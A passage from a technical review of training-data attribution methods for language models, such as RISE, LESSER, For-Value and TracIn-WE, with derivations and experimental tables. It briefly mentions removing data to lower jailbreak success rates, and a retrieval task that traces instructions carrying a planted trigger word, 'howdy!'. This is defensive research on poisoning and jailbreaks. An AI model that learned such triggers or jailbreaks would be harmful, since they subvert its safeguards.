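| 20% removed by a language-model judge | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| 20% removed by SimpleLoRIF | **37.0** | **30.3** | **41.3** | **7.0** |

For the Qwen model, this is a relative fall of 22%. Success rates also fell, though by less, for a second attack that spreads a harmful request over several turns. Scores on knowledge, coding and mathematics tests mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

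The comparison with random removal is good evidence that the gradient scores identified data that mattered as a group. It is weaker evidence about individual examples, because the researchers didn't remove each one separately and retrain, and the scores came from a different model from the ones they fine-tuned. The filter also removed 39% of a subset called WildJailbreak, including at least one plain refusal of a harmful request. Some of the gradient similarity may therefore reflect a shared subject rather than a tendency to make the model's answers unsafe.

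## Using only the output layer

Compressing a gradient saves storage but still requires the backward pass. A method that uses only the output layer can skip that pass, which cuts the computation to about a third. Its scores leave out the other layers' contributions, and the evidence on how much this matters varies with what the scores are used for.

### The last-layer convention in classifiers

Researchers used last-layer gradients for attribution well before large language models. Garima and colleagues used them to compare TracIn with influence functions on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues mention three other methods that use these gradients: BADGE, which picks images for people to label, and GLISTER and GRAD-MATCH, which pick subsets of a training set.

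One reason to use only the output layer is its small size. A classifier with 512 features and ten classes has 5,120 weights in its last matrix. The Hessian for those weights has about 26 million entries, so an ordinary computer can store and invert it exactly.

The other reason is convexity. If $h$ is the feature vector that enters the last layer and $w_v$ is the row of weights for class $v$, the loss on an example of class $y$ is

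$$L = -w_y\cdot h + \log\sum_v \exp(w_v\cdot h)$$

The first term is linear in the weights and the second is convex, so with fixed features the last layer is a logistic regression with a convex loss, as the influence function's derivation assumes. Adding the same vector to every row of the weight matrix leaves the predictions unchanged, so the loss is flat in some directions, but a little damping fixes this. In real training the features also change, so this argument covers only part of a training example's effect.

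Language models lose much of this size advantage because their output layers are large. In the 1.54-billion-parameter model discussed earlier, the output layer has 233 million weights, and its Hessian would have about $5\times10^{16}$ entries. The three language-model methods in this section therefore ignore curvature and compare gradients with a dot product or cosine. Ran and colleagues also point out that the earlier work on last layers mostly concerned classifiers, so it doesn't show whether using only the output layer works for a model that generates text.

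### For-Value

The output layer's gradient is the product of the error (the predicted probabilities, with 1 subtracted from the correct token's) and the final hidden state, and a forward pass supplies both. *For-Value* (Deng, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scores each candidate by the dot product of its gradient with the test example's. To save computation, it keeps only the vocabulary entries for tokens that occur in the test example or the current batch of candidates.

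The justification for using only the output layer is the unconstrained features assumption, that a large enough network can produce any hidden state for any context. Under this assumption, each context's hidden state behaves like a separate free parameter, so training on one text can't change the hidden states of another, and the two texts share only the output layer. This simplifies the mathematics but ignores the main concern about the method, which is that all texts in a real transformer pass through the same lower layers. A training step on one text therefore changes the hidden states of others.

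For-Value did very well on the test that Kwon and colleagues designed for DataInf, which checks whether the top-ranked candidates are of the same type as the test example. On maths word problems with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, 99.8% of For-Value's top candidates were of the right type, compared with 87.8% for DataInf and 59.2% for the dot product of LoRA gradients. Comparing embeddings without the error term reached only 14.6%, so the prediction error clearly adds a lot of information on this task. As before, though, a candidate of the same type may not have changed the answer. Deng and colleagues also define their score at the pretrained model, before any fine-tuning.

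### RISE

RISE (Readout Influence Sketching Estimator), the method that Ran and colleagues propose, starts from the same two factors but adds a comparison by meaning and compresses the result much further. For each text, it works as follows:

1. Run the model forward and record the final hidden state $h$ and the predicted probabilities at every position.
2. Take the 256 most probable tokens, keep the smallest group that covers 92% of their combined probability, and add the correct token if it is missing.
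3. Rescale the kept probabilities to sum to 1, then subtract 1 for the correct token. This gives a sparse error vector $r$.
4. Multiply $r$ by the transposed output matrix $W$ to get a shorter vector, $g = W^\top r$.
5. Compress $r$, $g$ and $h$ separately, and scale each one to length 1.
6. Form the outer products $rh^\top$ and $gh^\top$ from the compressed vectors, add them up over all positions, and store the two sums.

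The score of a candidate is a weighted sum of two dot products, one for each stored sum, with weights of 0.7 and 1.

#### The lexical and semantic channels

The lexical channel, $rh^\top$, compares errors token by token, so "cat" and "kitten" are as different as "cat" and "stock". The semantic channel, $gh^\top$, replaces each token with its row in the output matrix, where related words tend to have similar rows.

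Suppose the vocabulary contains only "cat", "kitten" and "stock", with output vectors (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, −1). At some position, the model predicts probabilities of 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6 for both the test example and a candidate. The correct token is "cat" in the test example and "kitten" in the candidate.

| | Test example | Candidate | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical error $r$ | (−0.8, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.2, −0.8, 0.6) | 0.04 |
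| Semantic error $g$ | (−0.64, −0.48) | (−0.44, −1.08) | 0.86 |

The two texts have almost no similarity in the lexical channel but a lot in the semantic channel, because in both texts the model's prediction should have moved away from "stock" and towards a word for a cat.

Strictly speaking, the semantic channel is the gradient for an imaginary square matrix $M$ just below the output layer, not for the output layer itself. $M$ starts as the identity, so it changes nothing. If the output scores are $z = WMh$, the gradient for $M$ at $M = I$ is $W^\top r h^\top$, or $gh^\top$. The semantic channel therefore captures some of what the layers below could do, since they can move the hidden state towards "cat" and "kitten" together. Computing it still requires no backward pass, just one multiplication by $W^\top$.

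Ran and colleagues illustrate the two channels with the test sentence "The cat is sleeping on the blanket" and seven candidates, which they rank using Pythia-410M, a small open model.

| Candidate | Lexical rank | Semantic rank |
|---|---|---|
| Cat sleeps on blanket | 1 | 2 |
| Kitten napping on throw | 2 | 1 |
| Tabby dozed on quilt | 3 | 3 |
| Sleepy cat, blanket ad | 4 | 5 |
| Cat food, blanket orders | 5 | 6 |
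| Feline dozing on coverlet | 6 | 4 |
| Stock market crashed | 7 | 7 |

The semantic channel moves the hardest paraphrase above the two ads. The lexical channel had already ranked the other two paraphrases above the ads, probably because the hidden states also carry meaning. This example illustrates the method but does not test attribution, because these sentences were not in the model's training data.

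A larger comparison supports the semantic channel more strongly. The task was to pick out medical texts from a mixture of medical and financial ones, scored by the area under the precision-recall curve for the top 50 candidates, where 1 is perfect. Pythia-1B scored 0.85 with the lexical channel, 0.92 with the semantic channel and 0.92 with both. A smaller model, with 160 million parameters, scored 0.57, 0.67 and 0.70, so combining the channels helped more there.

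#### Sparse errors and CountSketch

Most of the error vector's entries can be dropped because a dot product depends on products of entries, and small entries have much smaller products. A thousand tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each hold 10% of the total probability, but their squares add up to only 0.00001. Ran and colleagues measured the 128 most probable tokens plus the correct one, about 0.24% of the vocabulary, and found that they held 85.6% of the probability and 99.6% of the error vector's squared length. The correct token accounts for much of that squared length, but the share was still 95.9% without it. The semantic error computed from the shortened vector had an average cosine of 0.993 with the one computed from the full vector.

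RISE then compresses the vectors with CountSketch, a random projection in which each input entry affects only one output entry. A hash function assigns every vocabulary token to one of $K$ buckets and gives it a random sign. Each entry of the compressed vector is the signed sum of the entries in one bucket. An error vector with 128 non-zero entries takes 128 additions, whereas a dense random matrix with 128 rows would take 16,384 multiplications. As with other random projections, the dot product of two compressed vectors equals the original dot product on average. In its smallest setting for a 32-billion-parameter model, RISE keeps eight numbers for each hidden state, so the error in the cosine for a single pair of positions can be around 0.35. Comparing two whole texts combines many such pairs, which should reduce this error somewhat.

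Scaling every vector to length 1 has a bigger effect on what the score means. A token that the model already predicts confidently contributes almost nothing to the true gradient, but RISE gives it the same weight as a token that the model got badly wrong. RISE is therefore a similarity score computed from the components of the output-layer gradient, and it can differ considerably from the dot product of the gradients.

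#### Results on Pythia and OLMo

Ran and colleagues tested RISE on two families of models with public training data, Pythia (14 million to 6.9 billion parameters) and OLMo (1 to 32 billion). Each of their three main tasks has a pool of 5,000 candidates:

- 438 instructions contain the trigger word "howdy!", and the test examples are outputs that contain it too.
- 500 medical texts are mixed with financial ones, and the test examples are medical.
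- 500 well-written texts are mixed with junk, and the test examples are well written.

They scored the candidates with both a model fine-tuned on the task data and the original pretrained model. The original model never trained on the candidates, so its scores predict how useful the candidates would be rather than attribute anything to them. The table gives areas under the precision-recall curve for Pythia-6.9B, averaged over both versions of the model and several list lengths. RapidIn compresses each example's full gradient by random projection. The methods in the last two rows use only the text.

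| Method | Trigger word | Medical texts | Well-written texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | **0.998** | 0.909 | 0.830 |
| TrackStar | 0.795 | 0.925 | 0.476 |
| RapidIn | 0.475 | 0.881 | **0.854** |
| Text embeddings | 0.35 | **0.97** | 0.59 |
| BM25 | 0.27 | 0.92 | 0.52 |

RISE has the best average, mostly because of the trigger-word task. A searcher who knew what to look for would not need gradients for that task, since searching for the string "howdy!" finds every correct answer. On medical texts, both text-only methods beat RISE.

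Retrieval was much harder in larger pools. With the 32-billion-parameter model and about a million web documents, of which 464 contained the trigger, 5.9% of RISE's top ten were correct, compared with 3.0% for BM25. In the top 100, BM25 did better, at 5.2% compared with 3.4% for RISE. RISE was stronger on a test of tracing facts to texts in a pool of the same size, where its top ten had a recall of 32%, compared with 2% for TrackStar.

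The researchers also used the 32-billion-parameter model to pick 5,000 texts from a pool of 50,000, nine-tenths of it junk, and continued training Pythia-1B on them. RISE's selection was 87.6% well-written text, compared with 65.1% for TrackStar and 63.8% for BM25. On held-out well-written text, the model's perplexity (the exponential of its average loss, so lower is better) fell to 2.33 with RISE and 6.63 with TrackStar. Training on RISE's selection didn't improve the model's score on a science exam, which was 26.9% beforehand, 26.6% afterward and 28.3% after training on a random selection instead.

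#### Storage

Ran and colleagues report that RISE's index for Pythia-1B is 28 to 112 times smaller than RapidIn's, depending on RISE's settings. For 5,000 candidates, they list 16.9 MB for RISE's smallest setting and 1.6 GB for RapidIn, a factor of about 95 rather than 112.

Much of the saving comes from stronger compression rather than the choice of layer. RapidIn kept 65,536 numbers per example, while RISE kept 6,144 or 1,536. Compressing a full gradient that far would probably reduce accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show by how much. RISE's more basic advantage is that it built its index in 44 seconds, compared with 27 minutes for RapidIn. RapidIn ran out of memory with the 32-billion-parameter model, but TrackStar, which uses gradients from throughout the network, did not.

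### How much of the signal is in the output layer

Ran and colleagues motivate RISE by arguing that influence concentrates in the output layer. Their main evidence is that the squared gradient length, which they call gradient energy, is 27.8 times as large in the output layer of OLMo-3-32B as in an average layer inside the network.

That sounds overwhelming until the layers are counted. The model has 64, so leaving aside the embedding layer, the output layer's share of the total is

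$$\frac{27.8}{27.8+64} \approx 0.30$$

This agrees with the value of about 0.3 used for large models elsewhere in the analysis. The output layer has far more energy than a typical layer, but about 70% of the energy is in other layers.

The ratio also grows with depth. Assuming that error signals shrink on their way down, Ran and colleagues prove a lower bound on the ratio that becomes roughly proportional to the number of layers. This growth doesn't favour the output layer, because if a network with twice as many layers has twice the ratio, the output layer's share stays the same.

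A layer's gradient energy is a poor guide to its effect on the ranking. A layer can have large gradients that are nearly the same for every example, and these add nearly the same amount to every score. Suppose the output layer contributes 100, 101 and 102 to the scores of three candidates, and the other layers contribute 0, 10 and −10. The totals are 100, 111 and 92. Almost all of each score comes from the output layer, but the other layers determine the order. Ranking by the output layer alone would put the third candidate first, although it has the lowest total.

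Ran and colleagues recognise this problem, so they also measured how well hidden states distinguish examples. They sampled 1,000 tokens, took the cosine between every pair of hidden states at each layer, and computed the variance of these cosines. If the variance is close to zero, all pairs are about equally similar and the hidden states can't help with ranking. The variance fell in the middle layers and rose again near the final one, both before and after fine-tuning.

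This shows that the final hidden states vary, but not that their variation tracks influence. Hidden states that split into two arbitrary clusters would also have high variance. The measurement also ignores the error signals, which are the other half of a middle layer's gradient. Variance follows a U shape across the layers, so it is high in the early layers too. In a search for the trigger word using hidden states alone, layer 1 performed best in both Pythia-1B and Pythia-2.8B, although RISE still beat it.

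Two further experiments in the same paper compare RISE with more direct uses of the output layer. With Pythia-14M and 500 candidates, the exact cosine similarity of output-layer gradients scored 0.84 on the trigger task, while the complete RISE method, which was supposed to approximate those gradients, scored 0.97.

The other experiment checked scores against retraining. It used Pythia-1B and 384 training runs on random halves of a 2,000-text pool.

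| Method | Linear datamodeling score |
|---|---|
| RISE | 0.204 |
| TrackStar, all layers | 0.178 |
| Cosine of final hidden states | 0.146 |
| TrackStar, output layer only | 0.053 |

Restricting TrackStar to the output layer lowered its score by about 70%. The loss should have been small if influence were concentrated there. RISE's good result probably owes a lot to its semantic channel and its rescaling, though no experiment separates their effects on this measure. According to RISE's theoretical analysis, its compression adds 10 to 15 times less variance than projecting a full gradient, but this variance is only the random error around the output-layer score. Omitting the other layers adds a separate error, which the analysis describes as irreducible.

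### LESSER

Data selection requires less than attribution, because the user needs a good training set and doesn't much care which individual examples are in it. For data selection, Zhang and colleagues built LESSER (Last-layer Error Signals for Scalable Example Ranking), which replaces the gradients in an existing selection method with output-layer gradients but keeps the selection rule. For fine-tuning data, LESSER sums the output-layer gradient over the response tokens, uses random signs to compress it to 64 by 128 numbers, and scales the result to length 1.

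The main comparison was with LESS, which needs LoRA gradients at four checkpoints from a warm-up run. LESSER needs only one forward pass through the base model, which the researchers calculated takes 9.7 times fewer operations. Extrapolating from a timed run on 10,000 candidates, they estimated that processing 197,196 candidates with Llama-2-7B on one A100 GPU would take 3.2 hours with LESSER and 56 hours with LESS, a 17.8-fold speedup. Most of that speedup comes from LESS's use of four checkpoints. LESSER was 4.4 times faster than LESS with a single checkpoint.

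#### Performance after fine-tuning

The researchers selected data for five tasks with four models of 3 to 7 billion parameters, choosing 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples each time. They fine-tuned every model three times on each selection. Across the 60 combinations of task, model and selection size, LESSER's score differed on average by 1.3 points from LESS's, by 2.2 from that of RDS+ (a selection method based on hidden states), and by 2.6 from that of random selection.

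These are absolute differences, which count wins and losses alike. When the signs are kept, LESSER averages 0.2 points below LESS and 2.1 points above random selection. More than a third of the lead over random selection comes from one setting, where OLMo3-7B's score on school maths problems dropped to 28.7 after training on 5,000 random examples, compared with 73.6 for LESSER. Without that setting, the lead is 1.4 points. With 5,000 or 10,000 examples, RDS+ did as well as LESSER on average.

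LESSER does about as well as LESS here, but neither beats random selection by much, so a difference between them would be harder to see. In a clearer test, the researchers sorted the pool by similarity to the target examples, divided it into ten equal bins, and trained a separate model on the top 500 examples from each. If the scores are informative, the loss on the target examples should rise from the closest bin to the furthest. The average rank correlation between bin and loss was 0.89 for LESS, 0.71 for LESSER and only 0.06 for RDS+. LESSER's scores therefore predict the effect of training on a group of examples, though less well than LESS's.

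#### Different examples, similar updates

LESSER and LESS reach similar scores with very different data. When each method selected 5,000 examples for Llama-2-7B, the average Jaccard similarity between the selections was 0.037, meaning that the examples chosen by both methods made up 3.7% of those chosen by either. The selections shared about 350 examples, compared with about 127 for two random selections.

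Some of the disagreement comes from LESS's warm-up, LoRA and optimiser correction. To isolate the choice of layers, Zhang and colleagues computed output-layer and full gradients on the same base model and ranked up to 3,000 candidates with each. The median rank correlation over 20 combinations of model and task was 0.52. When they added the network's layers from the top down, the correlation was only 0.65 with half of them included and reached 1.00 with all of them. A lot of the full-gradient ranking therefore depends on the lower half of the network.

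Despite this disagreement, in 19 of the 20 combinations the 10% of candidates that the output layer ranked highest also tended to get above-average contributions from the other layers.

They argue that the results are similar because training averages gradients over a batch. Suppose every useful example's gradient has a shared part of length 1 and an individual part of length 10, which is at right angles to the shared part and to the other examples' individual parts. The gradients of two such examples have a cosine similarity of 1/101, or about 0.01. In the average of 128 gradients, the shared part still has length 1, but the individual parts combine to a length of only $10/\sqrt{128}$, or about 0.88. The average gradients of two batches with no examples in common therefore have a cosine similarity of about 0.56.

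To test this, the researchers compared full-model gradients of batches of 128. Even random batches had a median cosine of 0.81, because almost any instruction data pushes the model in some common direction. They subtracted that common direction and compared what was left:

| Compared with a batch chosen by LESS | Median alignment |
|---|---|
| Another batch from the same LESS selection | 0.53 |
| LESSER | 0.29 |
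| RDS+ | 0.03 |
| Random selection | about 0 |

Two batches from the same selection reach only 0.53, so LESSER's 0.29 is more than half of what one could reasonably expect. The measurement was made before fine-tuning, but selection seems to matter most early in training. After 10 of 80 training steps, the models trained on LESSER's and LESS's selections had reached 84% and 82% of their largest reduction in loss on the target examples, compared with 35% for random selection.

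Results from other kinds of training are consistent with the same explanation. In reinforcement learning, where each problem's gradient combines 16 sampled answers, output-layer and full-gradient rankings had a correlation of 0.69, and 69% of the selected problems were the same. The researchers also ranked "teacher" models whose answers a smaller model would learn from, using 2,048 answers per teacher. These rankings had a correlation of at least 0.94, and the top teacher was the same for both kinds of gradient in each of the three settings. But when the researchers used each kind of gradient to select the 64 most typical individual answers, the two sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.12.

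Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with LESS doesn't isolate the output layer, because the two pipelines also differ in their checkpoints, use of LoRA and treatment of the optimiser. The 1.3-point gap could therefore combine a loss from dropping the other layers with a gain from one of these other differences. Most of the scores for LESS and random selection come from an earlier study. When Zhang and colleagues repeated a few of those runs, the results for LESS agreed to within 0.9 points, but those for random selection differed by up to 3 points.

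Attribution may need the full gradient even where the output layer is enough for data selection. An engineer investigating one wrong answer reads individual training examples, so errors in the ranking don't average out as they can over a batch. With a rank correlation of 0.52 between the two rankings, an example near the top of the full-gradient ranking can easily be too far down the output-layer ranking for the engineer to see it.

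## Word embeddings, middle layers and the cancellation argument

Doubts about the output layer are older than the methods in the previous section. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (Yeh, Taly and colleagues, 2022) noted that researchers working with large text classifiers usually kept only the last layer's gradients to save computation. It argued that this makes the scores less informative, and recommended using the embedding layer instead. *First is Not Really Better Than Last* (Vitel and Chhabra, 2025) tested this argument on newer and larger models. It also reported poor results from the output layer, but found that the middle layers often worked better than the embeddings.

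### Gradients that cancel

Near the top of a classifier, texts with quite different wording can have similar hidden states because the network has reduced them to the few features that decide the class. Yeh and colleagues call this "shared logic". Most training examples then have sizeable gradients on the same weights, but gradients from different classes point in opposite directions and nearly cancel when summed, so the weights hardly move. Each example's score is a dot product that still uses its full gradient, so most examples get large positive or negative scores and the important ones are hard to identify.

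The cancellation ratio measures how much of this happens in a set of weights $W$:

$$C(W) = \frac{\sum_{c}\sum_{i}\eta_c\,\|\nabla_W L(z_i;\theta_c)\|}{\sum_{c}\|W_{c+1}-W_c\|}$$

$c$ indexes saved checkpoints and $i$ indexes training examples. The numerator sums the sizes of each example's push on the weights, and the denominator sums how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints.

If a single weight is trained on two examples with a learning rate of 1, and their gradients are +10 and −9, the sizes of the gradients add up to 19 but the weight moves by only 1, so the ratio is 19. If the gradients are instead +0.5 and +0.5, the sizes add up to 1 and the weight again moves by 1, so the ratio is 1. For a test example with a gradient of 1 on this weight, the examples in the first pair score 10 and −9 and those in the second score 0.5 each, but both pairs lower the test loss by the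 same total amount.

Large opposing scores can be correct. If the +10 example were removed and nothing else changed, the −9 example would push the weight a long way. But in real training, the remaining examples would usually limit this movement, so the final effect would be smaller than the score predicts. TracIn, the score that Yeh and colleagues modified, has no inverse-curvature term to correct for this.

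Yeh and colleagues' first evidence concerns biases, the constants that a network adds to a neuron's output regardless of the input. Nearly every example has a gradient on a bias. They trained a small convolutional network to sort news stories into four topics. Apart from the embeddings, it had 21,222 parameters, of which 102 were biases. The summed gradient sizes were 12% larger for the biases than for all the weights together, but the biases changed only about a sixth as much. Their cancellation ratio was 16,789, compared with 2,555 for the weights.

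To check whether this affected the scores, the researchers ran a deletion test. For each test example, they removed the highest-scoring training examples, retrained the model, and recorded the change in its output for the correct class. This output should fall. They also ran the test by removing the lowest-scoring examples, which should raise the output. Leaving the 102 biases out of the score strengthened the first effect from −0.036 to −0.065 and the second from 0.011 to 0.046.

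They then scored the training data with one layer at a time, always without biases.

| Layer used | Average cosine between examples' gradients | Cancellation ratio | Change after removing helpful examples | Change after removing harmful examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (embedding) | 0.035 | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second | 0.075 | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third | 0.21 | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
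| Last | 0.23 | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All | | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The embedding layer alone did about as well as the whole network. The examples rated harmful using the last layer were helpful, since removing them lowered the output for the correct class. These results fit the cancellation argument, but with only four layers in one small network, they would also fit an explanation based on any other property that changes steadily with depth.

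An analysis in the appendix of the same paper points to a problem that Hanawa and colleagues also found with the plain dot product, which is that training examples with long gradients dominate the rankings. Yeh and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to detect toxic comments. One training comment that ranked first for a test comment was among the 20 most helpful or 20 most harmful for 39 of 40 test comments. Of the 100 training comments with the highest output-layer scores, 49 were also among the 100 with the largest prediction errors, but only 22 were among the 100 whose hidden states were most similar to the test comment's. The researchers did not normalise any of the output-layer scores they tested, so gradient length may explain some of the output layer's bad results, and using a cosine might have improved them.

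### TracIn-WE

Yeh and colleagues call their method TracIn-WE, for "word embeddings". It computes the ordinary TracIn score from the embedding matrix alone. Since a text's embedding gradient covers only its own tokens, the sum runs over the tokens that both texts contain:

$$\text{TracIn-WE}(z,\text{test}) = \sum_{w\,\in\, z\,\cap\,\text{test}} \nabla_{w}L(z)\cdot\nabla_{w}L(\text{test})$$

Here $\nabla_w$ is the gradient for the embedding vector of token $w$. Like TracInCP, the full method adds up these scores over several checkpoints.

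The formula is sensitive to context, even though it resembles a word-overlap search, because the error signal passes through every other layer before it reaches the word embeddings. Yeh and colleagues show this with sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. Each pair contains "not" once. In one pair, someone finds a person annoying and does not like him; in another, someone finds reading boring and does not like to read. The dot product for "not" between these pairs is 0.34. When the second pair has the opposite label, the value is −0.12. When "not" appears in the phrase "not only", where it doesn't negate anything, the value is −0.05.

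The sum also shows which words contribute most to a score. One training comment, labelled non-toxic, contained both "lazy" and "end". Its score against a toxic test comment that called someone lazy was −9.2, of which "lazy" contributed −7.6. Its score against another toxic test comment, which mentioned the lazy days of summer and used "end" in a threatening way, was −3.45, of which "end" contributed −3.12. An engineer can therefore look for a problem with one word in a training example instead of discarding the whole example.

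A variant of TracIn-WE keeps only the ten positions in each text with the largest gradients. This saves storage for long texts and stops unimportant words from building up a large score just by occurring often. TracIn-WE is still slower than scoring with the last layer. In the small news classifier, each comparison took about 0.4 milliseconds, 50 times as long.

Even two texts with no words in common can have a non-zero score, because many models add special tokens at the start and end of every text. The gradients for these tokens reflect what the layers above have computed about the text. For example, Yeh and colleagues compared a pair about an annoying man whom the speaker doesn't like with a pair about a woman who finds reading boring and doesn't love to read. The start and end tokens contributed 1.15 to the score, but only −0.05 with an unrelated pair about learning the piano.

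#### Deletion tests on BERT and RoBERTa

The main experiments used BERT and RoBERTa. The researchers removed 10 to 100 training examples at a time, or 20 to 5,000 for MNLI, and retrained ten times for each setting. The toxicity experiment with BERT took about 48,000 fine-tuning runs for only 40 test comments. In the table below, the first number in each cell is the change after removing helpful examples, which should be negative. The second is the change after removing harmful ones, which should be positive. The shared-words score uses the output-layer formula with the same error term, but replaces hidden-state similarity with TF-IDF.

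| Task and model | Output layer | Shared words | TracIn-WE, top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT-small | −0.013 / 0.023 | −0.067 / 0.063 | **−0.099 / 0.151** |
| News topics, BERT-small | −0.021 / 0.028 | −0.090 / 0.072 | **−0.174 / 0.131** |
| MNLI, BERT-base | 0.006 / 0.026 | −0.004 / 0.005 | **−0.198 / 0.169** |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 / 0.003 | −0.001 / 0.006 | **−0.038 / 0.030** |

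On the two tasks with BERT-small, matching words worked much better than comparing final hidden states, and TracIn-WE worked better still. On MNLI, where a single negation can reverse the label, matching words had almost no effect and TracIn-WE had a large one, so the gradients must add something beyond word overlap. The RoBERTa result is less certain because its standard deviations are around 0.02.

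The researchers also tried to correct individual mistakes on 40 comments that the model had misclassified with low confidence. For each comment, they removed the 50 most harmful training examples and retrained the model. This corrected the mistake 73% of the time with TracIn-WE and 33% of the time with an influence function on the last layer. Retraining without removing anything corrected 30% of the mistakes, so removing the examples identified by the last-layer method made little difference.

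#### Texts with no words in common

The start and end tokens let TracIn-WE link texts that share no words, but the experiments don't show that it finds influential examples among such texts under normal training. Yeh and colleagues restricted each search to the 5,000 training comments, out of 50,000, that had the least word overlap with the test comment. Whichever method chose the comments, removing them had no effect in the expected direction.

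The method worked only when the researchers froze the embeddings during training. Removing helpful comments then changed the output by −0.018 with TracIn-WE and −0.006 with the output layer, while removing harmful ones changed it by 0.026 and 0.010. Without the start and end tokens and other common tokens, the TracIn-WE effects almost vanished. The researchers suspect freezing matters because it keeps the vectors of two synonyms similar if they start out that way. If training can change the vectors, a step on a text containing only one of the synonyms may make them less similar.

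Texts may influence each other even when they share no words. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* describes much larger models generalising from one language to another, where few words may match. Yeh and colleagues limit their claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification. They did not test models that generate text, the kind the output-layer methods of 2026 are for.

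### A test with wrong labels and newer models

Vitel and Chhabra tested the choice of layers on RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used eight tasks from GLUE, a benchmark of language-understanding tasks such as judging sentiment, grammar and whether two questions mean the same thing. For each task, they did the following:

1. Take up to 4,500 training examples and flip 20% of the labels.
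2. Fine-tune the model for ten epochs, using LoRA on the query and value projections, and keep the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss.
3. Score every training example against 500 validation examples with TracIn, cosine similarity and DataInf (the approximate influence function for LoRA), separately for different parts of the network.
4. Remove the 30% of training examples with the lowest scores.
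5. Fine-tune again from the original starting point and record the best accuracy on 500 new test examples.

They repeated this with ten random seeds. A perfect filter would remove every mislabeled example, plus randomly chosen correct examples amounting to 10% of the data.

The test is about cleaning a dataset, whereas Yeh and colleagues looked for the causes of individual predictions. A mislabelled example can have low scores for most validation examples and still be the main reason the model gets one of them right. The embeddings also stayed frozen during fine-tuning, so their gradients describe changes that training could not make.

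#### Cancellation and accuracy

Vitel and Chhabra computed the cancellation ratio from gradients at a single checkpoint, because tracking every example throughout training would have taken too much computation. A ratio of 1 means that all the gradients point the same way.

| Part of the network | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding layer | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| First quarter of the layers | 9.4 | 8.4 | 17.7 |
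| Second quarter | 10.5 | 5.8 | 16.4 |
| Third quarter | 9.4 | 4.4 | 15.6 |
| Last quarter | 8.5 | 4.0 | 15.7 |
| Output layer | 8.5 | 3.1 | 20.5 |

The embedding layer has the least cancellation in every model, as Yeh and colleagues found. But above the embeddings, the cancellation ratio doesn't generally rise with depth, and in Llama it keeps decreasing up to the output layer. Llama's output layer has almost as little cancellation as its embeddings, yet filtering with it gave some of the lowest accuracies in the study.

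The ratio also varies a lot among embedding weights, although its average is low. If a token occurs in only one training text, no other text's gradient can oppose that one, so the ratio for the token's embedding is 1 however informative the token is. Common tokens occur in many texts, whose gradients can oppose one another strongly. Vitel and Chhabra found some embedding weights whose gradients cancelled completely, which makes the ratio infinite.

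Within each part of the network, the rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy after filtering was between −0.3 and 0.3. If cancellation were a reliable warning sign, these correlations should have been clearly negative. They don't directly compare layers, though, and differences in difficulty between the eight tasks could have hidden a weak relationship. Correlations calculated separately for each scoring method were also weak, between −0.4 and 0.3.

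#### What their theorem proves

Vitel and Chhabra also prove that adding weights with high cancellation to a score can increase the gap between a mislabelled and a correctly labelled example. Suppose weights $\theta$ and $\omega$ have the gradients in the table, which give $\theta$ a low cancellation ratio of 3 and $\omega$ a high one of 19. The last three columns give the dot products with a validation example.

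| Training example | Gradient on $\theta$ | Gradient on $\omega$ | Score from $\theta$ alone, validation gradient 1 | Score from both, validation gradient (1, 1) | Score from both, validation gradient (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mislabelled | −0.5 | −9 | −0.5 | −9.5 | 8.5 |
| Correct | 1 | 10 | 1 | 11 | −9 |
| Size of the gap | | | 1.5 | 20.5 | 17.5 |

With the first validation example, adding $\omega$ makes the mislabelled example much easier to find. With the second, adding $\omega$ also widens the gap, but the filter would now remove the correct example. Both cases count as improvements under the theorem because its criterion is only the size of the gap.

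The theorem shows that at least one helpful validation example exists if the two weights' gradients agree in direction on some validation examples. Vitel and Chhabra acknowledge that adding such weights can also narrow the gap. With a validation gradient of (1, −0.1), for example, the gap shrinks to 0.4. The theorem therefore shows that high-cancellation weights don't always make scores worse, but Yeh and colleagues had argued only that they tend to. The experiments are more relevant to that claim.

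### Which layers found the wrong labels

Vitel and Chhabra compared layers by counting how often filtering with one part of the network gave higher accuracy than filtering with another on the same task and seed. The table gives these win rates for TracIn, the score that Yeh and colleagues used.

| Weights used for TracIn | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
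| TracIn-WE, top 10 | 0.49 | **0.56** | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| TracIn-WE | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Whole embedding layer | **0.54** | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| First quarter of the layers | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.42 | **0.61** |
| Second quarter | 0.40 | 0.54 | **0.57** | 0.48 |
| Third quarter | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.29 |
| Last quarter | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Output layer | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

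The embedding methods do better here than the paper's title suggests. The top-10 variant has the highest win rate on Llama and comes close to the best on Mistral. TracIn-WE and the whole embedding layer should give identical scores under the formula, since tokens missing from either text contribute nothing. The differences between those two rows presumably come from implementation details, so differences of a similar size elsewhere in the table may not mean much either.

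The other two scores strengthen the case for attention layers. On Qwen, cosine similarity had a win rate of 0.60 in the second quarter and 0.61 in the third, but only 0.19 with the embeddings. DataInf was too computationally demanding to run on the embeddings. On Mistral, DataInf did best in the second quarter, with a win rate of 0.60.

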